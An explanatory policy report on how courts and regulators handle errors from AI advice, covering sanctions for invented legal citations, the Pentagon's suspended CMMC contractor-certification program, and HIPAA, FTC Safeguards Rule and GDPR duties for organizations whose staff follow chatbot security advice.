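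No published study seems to have measured whether lawyers make fewer such errors per AI-assisted filing after courts begin to punish them. A good study would check random samples of filings from before and after a well-publicized sanction, and compare courts that fine heavily with courts that only warn. AI could do some of the checking, but researchers would have to confirm each flag by hand. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a checker based on GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. False alarms would make up an even larger share of the flags in real filings, where errors are rarer.

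The penalties may be too small to make lawyers check their briefs. In an invented example, checking a brief takes time worth $900. An unchecked brief has a 20% chance of containing a fake case, and someone catches half of these. At the median penalty of $3,000, skipping the check costs the lawyer an average of $300 in fines. Checking pays only if discipline, lost clients and embarrassment add at least $6,000 to the cost of getting caught. They may well add that much for a lawyer with a good reputation. Rodriguez would make skipping the check more costly by letting judges award the opponent's legal fees more freely and by ending the 21-day grace period for invented cases.

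Higher penalties, however, do little to deter a lawyer who trusts the tool and so sees no risk. Publicity about sanctions may help more by teaching such lawyers that the risk exists.

### Why these errors are easy to catch

Court filings are usually public and carry the name of someone who is responsible for them. The opponent gains by discrediting them and can find out within minutes that a cited case doesn't exist. The judge can punish the signer without waiting for another agency to act. Because the opponent does much of the checking, enforcement costs the state little, but the opponent's legal fees can be high. In one case in Puerto Rico, a court approved payment for more than 250 hours that opposing lawyers had spent dealing with filings that contained false citations.

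Even so, some errors get through. In a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on nonexistent cases, the trial judge signed it, and the problem came out only on appeal. Misused real cases are harder to catch than invented ones because someone has to read the cases themselves. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in a slightly later version of Charlotin's database involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for.

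Other uses of AI advice lack some or all of these conditions.

| | Court filing | Lawyer's advice to a client | Therapist's AI-drafted plan | Clerk's payroll change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sees it** | Opponent, judge and usually the public | The client | The therapist and perhaps the client | The employer's staff |
| **Who has a motive to check** | The opponent | The client, who may lack the knowledge | The client, who may lack the knowledge | The employer |
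| **Who can punish** | The judge, within the case | A court or the bar, usually after a complaint | The licensing board, usually after a complaint | The employer |
| **How an error shows** | The cited case doesn't exist | Often only in a later dispute | The client gets worse, which has many possible causes | Staff don't get paid |

Payroll is most like the courtroom, because the employer can inspect the change, has a reason to, and has power over the clerk. In therapy, nobody has the job of proving the therapist wrong. A regulator could partly make up for this by requiring therapists to keep the AI's draft alongside the final plan and inspecting a random sample, but it would need staff and access to confidential records. Contractors that certify their own security to the government also have no opponent who reads every statement.

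Most legal advice never reaches a court. Suppose a woman asks a lawyer whether she can still sue a former employer. The lawyer's AI tool invents a ruling under which her claim is too late, the lawyer passes this on, and she gives up. There is no filing for an opponent or a judge to check, and she hired a lawyer because she couldn't assess the law herself. Confidentiality also keeps regulators from sampling such advice. Charlotin's database therefore provides almost no information about how often AI errors affect private advice. Court sanctions may even draw attention away from private advice, since a busy lawyer who knows that judges punish false citations has good reason to check court filings first.

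## Defense contractors: security rules and how they are checked

No opposing party checks a defense contractor's statement that it keeps sensitive information safe, just as none checks a lawyer's private advice. For years the US government mostly took contractors' word. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was to add outside inspections. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the main round of inspections, four months before it was due to begin.

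### Which systems may receive the information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) includes export-controlled technical data, law enforcement files and some personal data, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires defense contractors who handle CUI to meet the 110 security requirements in the NIST SP 800-171 standard and to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. They must also pass these duties on to subcontractors who receive the information.

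The clause doesn't mention AI, but it sets a condition for cloud services, which include most chatbots. If a contractor uses an outside cloud service to store, process or transmit the protected information, the service must meet security requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services.

Suppose an engineer at a small company that machines valves for submarines pastes a controlled specification into a public chatbot and asks it to plan the cutting steps. The text goes to the provider's servers. An ordinary consumer account is unlikely to meet the FedRAMP condition, so the company has broken the clause even if the answer is excellent. It has probably also failed two of the NIST requirements, which tell it to limit the use of external systems and to control what staff process on publicly accessible ones. The clause treats disclosure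 to unauthorized people as a compromise, so the company should probably report the incident within 72 hours and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. (If a foreign employee of the provider could read the specification, it might also have to worry about a deemed export.)

The engineer could lawfully have asked the same question and received the same answer from a model in an approved cloud or an open-weight model on the company's own protected computers. The rule therefore places little burden on legitimate users once the company has paid for a suitable system. The company can block public chatbots on its network, but it will have trouble noticing an employee who types the specification into a personal phone.

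### Who may act on the advice

Now suppose the engineer pastes in nothing sensitive and only asks the chatbot which settings to change so that a supplier can connect to the company's file server. The new settings let in the supplier, but they also let in anyone else on the internet. The rules on cloud services and external systems don't cover the question, because no controlled information went to the chatbot.

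NIST SP 800-171 also requires a company to review, approve and log changes to its systems, to analyze the security effects of a change before making it, and to train staff for their security duties. An engineer who changes the settings without approval puts the company in violation. But if a manager approves a change without understanding it, the log will look much the same as if an expert had studied the change.

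Neither the clause nor the 110 requirements specifically covers AI advice or sets qualifications for the person who judges it. The requirements on changes still work as a general rule for relying on advice from any source. This is mostly an advantage, since a wrong answer from an internet forum can create the same vulnerability as one from an AI. A gap remains in who may approve a change, which a company could close with an internal policy that only named security staff may approve changes to anything that controls access.

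The rules may not cover the untrained payroll clerk. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, quotes the official definition of CUI. It excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems, unless that information came from the government or was created or held for the government. A contractor's ordinary payroll records are therefore excluded. If payroll runs separately from the systems that hold or protect CUI, the clerk can follow a chatbot's advice without breaking these rules.

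### The AI sections of the 2026 defense act

Congress added rules specific to AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to apply it to the companies that develop, deploy or host that AI. The framework is mainly meant to address theft of the models and tampering with them or their training data. The section mostly concerns suppliers of AI and would not determine whether the valve company's engineer may follow a chatbot's advice.

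Under the act, a progress report to Congress was due on June 16, 2026. Contractors have no duties under the framework until the Pentagon writes it into their contracts. The Pentagon's August summary of CMMC requirements listed nothing specific to AI. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to build the framework on existing programs such as CMMC, so the suspension leaves the framework's basis uncertain.

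Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the department. The section also addresses AI from other companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

A ban on a named developer's model is fairly easy to write but hard to check, because someone can run a downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection. It may also disadvantage careful contractors. Running an open-weight model in-house is one way to keep CUI off outside servers, and the best such models are Chinese. By Raschka's measure, a contractor who had to avoid all the Chinese ones would lose about three months of progress. That loss is small if the worry is a hidden flaw in the model, though the section applies whether or not anyone has found one.

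### Why the Pentagon wanted outside assessors

Defense contractors with CUI have had to follow the NIST requirements since 2017. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they were not following them consistently, and GAO describes CMMC as the response. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a 2022 inspector general review of 10 research contractors found all 10 in violation. Ten companies are too few to give a rate for the whole industry, but this result would be very unlikely if violations were rare.

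The Pentagon established CMMC in 2020 and simplified it in 2024 after complaints about cost and complexity. The program kept the NIST requirements and added three levels of checks on whether contractors meet them.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Planned check | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Federal contract information, which is nonpublic information from ordinary contract work | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Self-assessment every year |
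| **2** | CUI | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years for defense-related CUI; self-assessment for the rest | Self-assessment every three years |
| **3** | CUI that needs more protection, as in critical programs | 134 | Pentagon assessors every three years | Contracts may not require this level |

At every level, a company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. Outside assessors were to read a company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures. An assessor could ask the valve company's staff which AI tools they use and compare the answers with the company's written policy. In a self-assessment, the person asking these questions works for the company and may have written the policy.

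Phase I started on November 10, 2025, and required only self-assessments in most cases. From November 10, 2026, Phase II would have made outside certification a condition for winning many contracts involving CUI. Two more phases would have brought in Level 3 and extended the program to all covered contracts by November 2028.

### Too few assessors

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC Phase II and all later phases. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told reporters that "the math just simply doesn't math" (DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*). SecureWorld's *The CMMC Phase II Suspension* puts the numbers at about 100 authorized assessment organizations for more than 100,000 contractors.

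The shortage is real, but the figure of 100 refers to firms, not people. According to GAO, the program had 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, with another 28 firms going through approval. The figure of 100,000 also looks high compared with the Pentagon's earlier estimate. Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Suspends CMMC Third Party Certification, Orders 60-Day Review* puts the number of contractors expected to need outside certification at 76,598 and says fewer than 2% of them had it.

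Even at the lower estimate of 76,598 companies, assessing each one every three years would require about 25,500 assessments a year. If each assessment takes a team of three, which is an assumption, the 633 assessors could form 211 teams, and each team would have to finish an assessment about every two working days. The Pentagon didn't need that pace immediately, because a company would have needed the certificate only when it competed for a covered contract, but it did need far more assessors than it had.

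GAO had warned about this in March. The Pentagon depended on private firms to build enough capacity and had no documented plan in case they didn't. Officials told GAO they could waive the assessment requirement where necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose of verifying that companies comply. The suspension can be seen as a waiver for all contractors, which at least treats them alike.

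### What the department says it saves

In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Davies says CMMC creates "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. Michael Duffey, the department's head of acquisition, argues that the program excludes startups and would force companies out of the defense market when the country needs them most. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, so a rule that drives many of them away could delay weapons and leave the military dependent on a few large firms.

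CSIS cites a Pentagon estimate that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at Level 2, including the company's own preparation and about $31,000 for the assessment firm. The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates that total costs can reach $594,000. The difference is largely the cost of new systems, encryption, staff and other measures needed to meet the NIST requirements. Contractors with CUI have been required to take these measures since 2017, with or without CMMC.

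By these figures, the assessment makes up about a sixth of the largest bills. Suspending it saves a company that already complies up to $102,000. A company that doesn't comply saves more only if it keeps breaking its contract.

Contractors gave similar accounts when the Pentagon asked for comments in July. *CMMC Pause*, by the security firm Hive Systems, describes internal summaries of 997 of those comments, which Federal News Network later obtained. Respondents often named software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and doubts about which information needs protection. Some also complained about the price of outside assessments. Hive Systems works in this market and has an interest in continued demand, but like CSIS, it distinguishes the cost of security from the cost of proving it.

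CSIS reports that large contractors have been demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors that don't currently handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), in case they need to share some later. For a shop that only makes brackets from public drawings, the whole cost is unnecessary. Clearer labels on CUI and limits on such demands would help the shop more than a pause in inspections, since a large contractor could still require a certificate during the pause.

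Grants or loans could also help. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* mentions a proposed $50 million grant program for small and nontraditional contractors, which would pay for about 490 first assessments at $102,000 each. CSIS suggests ten-year loans, which could reach more companies for the same money because most borrowers would repay them.

### The case against the pause

Foreign intelligence services remain a threat despite the July suspension. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) points out that adversaries still find the defense supply chain attractive because much sensitive information sits outside government networks. A small supplier can hold the same technical data as a large one, and CSIS notes that a company's size doesn't reduce the damage if someone steals it. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former chief information officer at the Pentagon,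 also opposed loosening the standard.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, told the Pentagon there is "absolutely no substitute" for outside assessment. Its role depends on such assessments, so it has an interest in saying this. The inspector general had no such interest and found much the same problem with self-reporting.

The department answers that it has kept the security requirements and will make some assessments of its own. Contractors therefore still have a duty to meet the requirements, but this is weak assurance that they will comply, because the failures of contractors' self-assessment led to CMMC. The shortage of assessors is a better argument for the pause than the cost. It justifies a slower start, or inspections limited to the most sensitive contracts, and the 92 assessment firms could have done some of those inspections in November.

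Davies wants a program less focused on assessments at a single point in time, particularly given advanced AI threats, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). A three-year certificate provides little information about a chatbot the staff started using last month. Continuous monitoring of a company's systems could detect its use, but someone outside the company would still have to review the results.

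### What became of the 60-day review

A task force had 60 days to review the whole program. Two days before the deadline, Davies said the department was still reviewing more than 1,100 industry responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. More than half of the respondents supported the pause.

In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems' summary, the short-term steps include more consistent guidance for assessors, better labels on CUI, and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. The medium-term steps include credit for work companies have done under other security standards, new deadlines for fixing gaps, and a move to the newer Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form.

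These are options, and no final decision seems to have followed by early December. The Pentagon asked companies which of the 110 requirements meaningfully reduce risk. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, takes the question as a hint that the Pentagon may require fewer than 110. Dropping requirements would lower the larger part of the compliance cost, which the pause does not affect, but it would also lower the standard that Davies and Duffey say they are keeping.

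The Pentagon could restart outside certification quickly because it ordered the suspension by memorandum and left the regulations unchanged (NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*). For now, program offices must remove the requirement from open solicitations, and contracting officers must remove it from existing contracts at the next opportunity. A contractor that has already paid for a certificate has lost much of its advantage over competitors that waited.

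### How honest are the scores?

Contractors enter the results of their self-assessments in a government database. A perfect score under NIST SP 800-171 is 110, and missing requirements can lower the score to as little as minus 203.

*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August 2026 that contractors doubted the accuracy of their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covered two industry surveys from that week, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, and found a similar gap between contractors' confidence in their compliance and their ability to prove it. Both companies sell help with compliance, so they benefit when contractors are worried. Still, respondents have little reason to report worse scores than they have.

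The best evidence would be an audit that rescored a random sample of self-assessed companies and published the differences. No such government audit seems to be public. The inspector general's reviews found violations but didn't compare each company's claimed score with a verified one.

One court case allows that comparison for a single company, MORSE Corp, a defense contractor in Massachusetts. MORSE reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. According to the Justice Department, MORSE didn't correct the database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It had also used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met the FedRAMP Moderate standard, the same condition the valve company's engineer ignored. MORSE paid $4.6 million.

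The case came under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A private person can start a case on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The MORSE case started this way, as did one that two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought against Georgia Tech Research Corporation. They alleged, among other things, that a laboratory had gone without antivirus software and that the reported score of 98 was for an environment that did not exist. The corporation settled for $875,000.

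Insiders therefore do some of the work that opposing lawyers do in court. They can see which requirements the company skips, and the reward gives them a reason to report it. But they risk their careers by doing so, and a company of 15 people may not have anyone who both understands the requirements and wants to sue.

Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* says a company is liable for the false certification itself, whether or not anyone breaks in. This makes the law useful before any harm occurs. Jenner & Block adds that the pause may increase the risk of such cases because the government now relies mainly on companies' own statements, and *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) makes the same argument. An outside assessor would have caught some false scores before the company signed a contract based on them.

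A company that sincerely misreads a requirement does not break the law, which punishes only false statements made knowingly. But "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Contractors who say in a survey that their scores may be wrong, and then affirm those scores to the government, could meet that definition.

Some settlements are also small. RSI Security cites a Justice Department announcement of June 18, 2026, that an Alabama defense contractor would pay $507,144 over cybersecurity violations. The SBA puts the possible full cost of compliance higher, at $594,000. The comparison is crude, because that contractor may have needed to spend far less, and a settlement also brings legal fees and perhaps lost contracts. But if a cheating company had a one in ten chance of getting caught, its expected payment would be about $51,000, which would not persuade it to spend several hundred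 thousand on compliance.

In these cases, the missing safeguards left records, such as an email contract or a score in a database. When an employee pastes a specification into a chatbot, the record is mainly with the provider. Unless the contractor monitors its network, the violation will probably be discovered only if the employee mentions it.

### Civilian contractors

On June 23, 2026, three weeks before the suspension, the council that writes the general federal purchasing rules proposed similar duties for companies that work for civilian agencies. Many of these companies have handled CUI without any comparable requirement. Mayer Brown expects the rule to affect potentially thousands of suppliers, including sellers of commercial products and services. The rule would exempt only off-the-shelf items.

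The proposed civilian rule largely follows the defense clause. Contractors would have to meet NIST SP 800-171, report incidents within 72 hours, pass these duties on to subcontractors and use only cloud services equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. An accountant who works for a civilian agency and pastes protected records into a public chatbot would face the same consequences as the valve company's engineer. But the civilian rule uses the newer Revision 3 of the standard, so a company that works for both civilian and defense agencies would have to meet two versions until the Pentagon adopts Revision 3.

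Its most useful addition is a form on which the agency must identify the CUI in each contract. Contractors have complained for years that they aren't told which information is controlled, and employees who don't know that can't keep it out of a chatbot. A contractor that finds what appears to be unlabeled CUI would have to tell the agency within 72 hours and protect the information in the meantime.

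The council also softened the January 2025 draft. It lengthened the reporting deadline from eight hours, removed language on contractors' liability for incidents, and dropped suspected incidents from the definition. Under the new definition, a company could argue that pasting a document into a chatbot is not an incident if no unauthorized person saw it. An agency could answer that sending the document to an unapproved provider is itself an unauthorized disclosure. The final text should settle this, because the argument will come up whenever an employee uses an unapproved chatbot.

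Comments on the proposal closed on July 23. It doesn't give an effective date or specify penalties. A civilian contractor that broke the rule could lose the contract or become ineligible for new ones, and one that lied about its security could face liability under the False Claims Act, as defense contractors already do.

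## Personal data: rules for organizations that handle it

Some CUI is personal data. Clinics, tax preparers and car dealers also hold a lot of personal data, often without a government contract or security staff. Three sets of rules, none of which mentions AI, require such organizations to protect that data: the US health privacy rules under HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996), the US Safeguards Rule for financial firms, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

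### A clinic moves its patient records

A hypothetical clinic has three doctors and 3,000 patients. Its office manager, who has no security training, asks a chatbot how the doctors could read patient records from home. She doesn't paste in any patient data. The chatbot recommends a popular consumer file-storage service, so she copies the records into one folder there and gives all three doctors the same password.

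HIPAA's Security Rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, applies to most US healthcare providers and health insurers and to vendors that handle patient data for them. The clinic has broken at least three of the rule's requirements. It had to analyze the risks to its records accurately and thoroughly, have a written contract in which the storage company promised to protect the records and report security incidents, and give each user a separate login so that it could trace who had opened what.

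Encryption is a less clear case. A clinic may skip encryption if it documents why encrypting would be unreasonable in its circumstances and uses an equivalent measure where that is reasonable, but the manager documented nothing.

The clinic is liable for all this because the Security Rule applies to organizations, not to individual employees. The rule has no exception for bad advice, so the clinic can't defend itself by blaming the chatbot. The storage company has its own security duties because it keeps patient records for the clinic. The chatbot's provider has none under HIPAA because it never received patient data. If the manager had pasted in a patient's file, the clinic would have needed a contract with the provider too. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, though state law may let them sue the clinic for negligence.

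HIPAA doesn't prohibit the manager from using a chatbot. If the chatbot had recommended a suitable service with a contract and separate logins, and had helped her write a sound risk analysis, the clinic could have complied. The clinic must also name a security official, but the rule doesn't require that person to know anything about security. In a clinic this small, the official may well be the office manager.

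HIPAA wouldn't cover the payroll clerk from the earlier example, even if she worked at this clinic, because the law's definition of protected health information excludes employment records that an organization holds as an employer.

### The same question at a tax preparer and in Europe

If the manager worked for a tax preparer with 3,000 clients, the Safeguards Rule would apply. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, covers financial firms under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) jurisdiction, including mortgage brokers, payday lenders and many car dealers that lease vehicles. Each firm must put a "Qualified Individual" in charge of its security program.

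The rule doesn't require this person to have a particular degree, certificate or number of years' experience. A firm could appoint its office manager, but after a breach it might have to explain why it considered her qualified. It can also hire an outside expert, as long as it remains responsible and names a senior employee to supervise the expert.

Unlike HIPAA's security official, the Qualified Individual can approve substitutes for certain safeguards. Anyone who logs in to the firm's systems must use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, unless the Qualified Individual approves an equally strong alternative in writing. Any substitute for encryption also needs the Qualified Individual's approval. So the manager couldn't lawfully replace these safeguards with a shared password on a chatbot's advice alone. Firms with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers don't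 need a written risk assessment or annual penetration tests, but they still need a Qualified Individual and the login and encryption safeguards.

In the EU, the clinic would be a "controller" under the GDPR, meaning an organization that decides why and how to use personal data. It must choose security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the available technology, the cost and the harm a leak could do to patients. It also needs a contract with the storage company. Patients can claim compensation from the clinic, and security failures can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

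Under the GDPR, organizations whose main activities involve large-scale use of health data must appoint a data protection officer with "expert knowledge of data protection law and practices". The preamble excludes a single doctor's patient files from large-scale use, but it is unclear whether a three-doctor clinic needs an officer. If it does, the officer advises and monitors, while management makes the decisions. The required expertise is also mainly legal, so an officer could know the GDPR thoroughly and still fail to notice that a folder is open to anyone with the link.

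### What kinds of rules these are

| Duty | HIPAA | Safeguards Rule | GDPR | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the data secure** | Reasonable and appropriate protection | Protection suited to the firm's size and the data's sensitivity | Protection suited to the risk | Outcome |
| **Assess the risks first** | Accurate and thorough analysis | Risk assessment, in writing for larger firms | Assessment of the risk, with a fuller study for high-risk uses | Reliance |
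| **Put someone in charge** | Security official; no stated qualifications | Qualified Individual; no stated credentials | Expert officer in some organizations, who only advises | Reliance |
| **Approve a weaker safeguard** | Written reasons for some safeguards | Approval by the Qualified Individual | No specific approval | Reliance |
| **Sign contracts with vendors** | Required | Required | Required | Closest to an access rule |

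All three regimes limit who may open personal records, but none limits who may ask an AI model for security advice. The contract requirement comes closest to doing so, because it determines which AI services may receive the records, but it doesn't apply to a question that contains no personal data.

None of the three rules forbids an organization from relying on AI advice. The Safeguards Rule comes closest to requiring a competent person to be responsible for the result, though only for certain decisions and without defining competence. HIPAA holds the organization responsible whether or not anyone there understood the advice. This approach puts little burden on a clinic that gets good advice, but it depends on someone eventually noticing bad advice.

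### When anyone would find out

The clinic's mistake could stay hidden for years because the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that enforces HIPAA, rarely examines an organization before something goes wrong. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024), OCR audited 207 organizations in 2016 and 2017 and had done no more audits by June 2024.

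Those audits covered at most 8 of the 180 requirements on OCR's list. Only two of the eight concerned security, and neither covered physical or technical safeguards. An audit could have caught the clinic's missing risk analysis but not its shared password. OCR found serious problems at more than 70 organizations and opened follow-up reviews of three.

The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) recommended that OCR make sure audited organizations correct their deficiencies. OCR refused, partly because it lacked money and partly because the law lets an organization pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a correction plan. OIG replied that an organization that pays a penalty must still comply with HIPAA. OIG closed the recommendation in July 2026, although OCR had not carried it out. It lists its other recommendation, that OCR audit physical and technical safeguards, as implemented.

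The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) reaches more organizations through its other work, but still only a small share of them, according to 2024 figures in its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*.

| OCR's HIPAA enforcement in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| New complaints | 30,256 |
| Complaint investigations completed | 1,370 |
| Compliance reviews closed | 797 |
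| Cases that ended in a payment | 22, totaling $9.9 million |
| Audits started | 0, for lack of money |

HHS estimates that HIPAA applies to 822,600 healthcare and insurance establishments and about 1 million vendors. OCR completed about one investigation or review for every 840 of these regulated organizations, and obtained a payment from about one in 83,000. The payments averaged about $5.50 per regulated organization. The rate per company is somewhat higher, since a hospital chain counts as many establishments. A careless clinic also runs a greater risk than a careful one. Still, the risk of a fine alone gives a small clinic little reason to spend money on security.

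Most reviews start because an organization reports its own breach. In 2024, OCR opened a review for each of the 663 reported breaches that affected 500 people or more. It opened only two for the 74,299 smaller breaches reported that year, according to HIPAA Journal. If a thief copies the clinic's whole folder and the clinic reports it, a review is almost certain, but the chance falls to about one in 37,000 if the thief copies only 400 patients' records, even though the clinic was equally careless. The shared password also makes it harder to notice a theft or work out how many records the thief opened.

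Patients are unlikely to discover the problem, because they can't see where the clinic stores its files. But they can tell when a clinic refuses to hand over their records, and such refusals lead to many cases. Hall Render's *OCR Reaches 55th HIPAA Right of Access Settlement* (2026) reports the latest one, from August. Complaints can also expose a security failure if someone knows about it. *Recent HIPAA Enforcement Trends and Compliance Considerations* describes a March 2026 settlement with the software company MMG Fusion that began with a complaint about an unreported incident affecting about 15 million people.

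A small practice that is caught can pay a large sum years later. Plastic Surgery Associates of South Dakota reported in July 2017 that ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, had infected its computers and affected 10,229 people. The federal Office for Civil Rights (OCR) found, among other things, that the practice had no adequate risk analysis. The practice paid $500,000 in May 2024. An Oklahoma ambulance service with a similar failure paid $90,000 about two years after OCR began investigating.

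OCR now has a program aimed at missing or poor risk analyses. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* reports 16 settlements involving such failures from January to August 2025 and none in the next six months. In April 2026, OCR announced four ransomware settlements totaling about $1.165 million, according to Medcurity (2026), which sells compliance services. Both kinds of case involve mistakes like the clinic's, but OCR usually discovers them only after an attack or a complaint.

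The other two regimes also depend heavily on organizations reporting themselves. A financial firm must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has taken unencrypted data on at least 500 consumers. The GDPR allows 72 hours and sets no minimum number of people, though an organization needn't report a breach unlikely to put anyone at risk. The European clinic would therefore have to report the theft of 400 medical records within 72 hours of noticing it.

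### Staff who use AI without approval

The office manager's employer could have approved her use of the chatbot if she had asked, but many employees don't ask. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, found that almost half of the employees asked about their own AI use admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into free public tools. About two-thirds had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

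The sample is large, but the answers are self-reported, and people may hide rule-breaking even in a survey. The researchers finished collecting responses in January 2025, and AI use has grown since. The survey also covered work in general, so it doesn't show how often anyone exposed patient data. KPMG sells advice on AI, which gives it some interest in the findings. Surveys by companies that sell tools for detecting unapproved AI warrant more caution, especially if the companies question only their own customers or count any chatbot use as a security risk.

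An employer can control employees' use of a cloud model fairly well on its own network by routing requests through a gateway, a program that logs them and blocks any that contain patient names or account numbers. But an open-weight model on a laptop works offline, so neither the gateway nor an AI provider has a record of the questions.

ctoadvisor's *Everyone Is a Regulated Industry Now*, an opinion piece without data, describes a further problem. An employee with an ordinary high-end laptop could use such a model to assemble personal data from sources that the employee may lawfully see one at a time. At the clinic, a receptionist might have access to the appointment calendar, a list of billing codes and a spreadsheet of lab deliveries. None of these names a patient's illness, but a model could match dates and times across them and produce a list of patients who probably have HIV. Access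 controls on the three files wouldn't prevent this, because the receptionist is allowed to open each of them.

The new list is itself sensitive health information, and the clinic doesn't know it exists. HHS has proposed that organizations inventory AI software that handles patient data and include it in their risk analysis, but the clinic can't inventory a program it doesn't know about.

Employers still have some control. They can block unapproved software on computers they own, as regulated industries have long done, and stop staff from copying records to personal devices. From the logs HIPAA requires, a clinic can also learn that a receptionist exported three years of appointments, though not what she did with them. A local model keeps patient data in-house, as it does a contractor's CUI, so a clinic could reasonably approve one on a protected computer and forbid local models everywhere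 else.

### Requiring a qualified person's sign-off

HIPAA lets a person with no security knowledge decide how to protect medical records. A legislature could fill this gap by requiring a qualified person to approve AI advice about personal data before an organization follows it.

The closest official model is in HHS's January 2025 proposal to update the Security Rule. The proposal would require each vendor that handles patient data to have a written analysis of its technical safeguards by someone with appropriate cybersecurity knowledge and experience, and a certification that the analysis is accurate. HHS estimated that this would take an information security analyst two hours and cost about $240, at $119.94 an hour including overhead.

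After receiving nearly 5,000 comments, HHS moved the target date for the final rule on that update from May 2026 to July 2027 (Fierce Healthcare, *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*). Its status has also changed from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). The existing rule remains in effect (HHS, *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*). Meanwhile, HHS has gone ahead with a different change, which will give patients their records faster and sets rules for sharing them with apps (Hughes, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, 2026).

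For the clinic's decision about where to store its records, a sign-off would probably be worth the money. A competent reviewer would notice the missing contract and the shared password within minutes. HHS's calculations imply that a breach costs about $500 for each person affected, or $1.5 million for 3,000 patients. Two-hour reviews at $240 each would pay for themselves if one in 6,250 prevented such a breach. If a small clinic's breach cost only a tenth as much, one in 625 would have to. The review might take longer than two hours, though, because HHS assumed that vendors had already documented their safeguards, and the clinic hasn't.

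The cost is much higher if the duty applies to every piece of AI advice. If the manager asks five questions a week about passwords, backups and email, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each answer, the reviews would cost about $7,500 over 50 weeks. She would probably stop asking, or ask without telling anyone. Some of the answers might have made the clinic safer, since a chatbot's advice to encrypt backups is better than no advice.

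A rule about AI advice would also be easy to evade. The manager could say she found the idea on a website, and the clinic would have no reason to contradict her. It makes more sense to require approval for moving records to a new service, opening them to remote users, or removing a safeguard, whatever prompted the change. The Safeguards Rule already takes this approach to encryption and logins, and defense contractors must similarly approve changes to their systems.

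Lawmakers would then have to define "qualified". A strict definition, such as a particular certificate, could create a shortage like the one that halted CMMC inspections, while a loose one would let the manager approve her own decisions after a short online course. Vague technical standards cause a related problem. EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), from a group of companies that make electronic health records, objects that the proposed update refers to "authoritative sources" on passwords without naming any. A small clinic would have to work out which sources count and might well ask a chatbot.

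A two-hour annual review of each of the 822,600 healthcare and insurance establishments would cost about $197 million, or $240 per establishment, and require roughly 900 full-time analysts. That is far less than the $9 billion HHS expects its whole update to cost in the first year. HIPAA Journal argues that the update would hurt small and rural providers most because their margins are very thin. This argument is much weaker against a $240 review, particularly if 50 clinics share one reviewer, but a clinic that also had to replace its old computers to get approval would pay far more.

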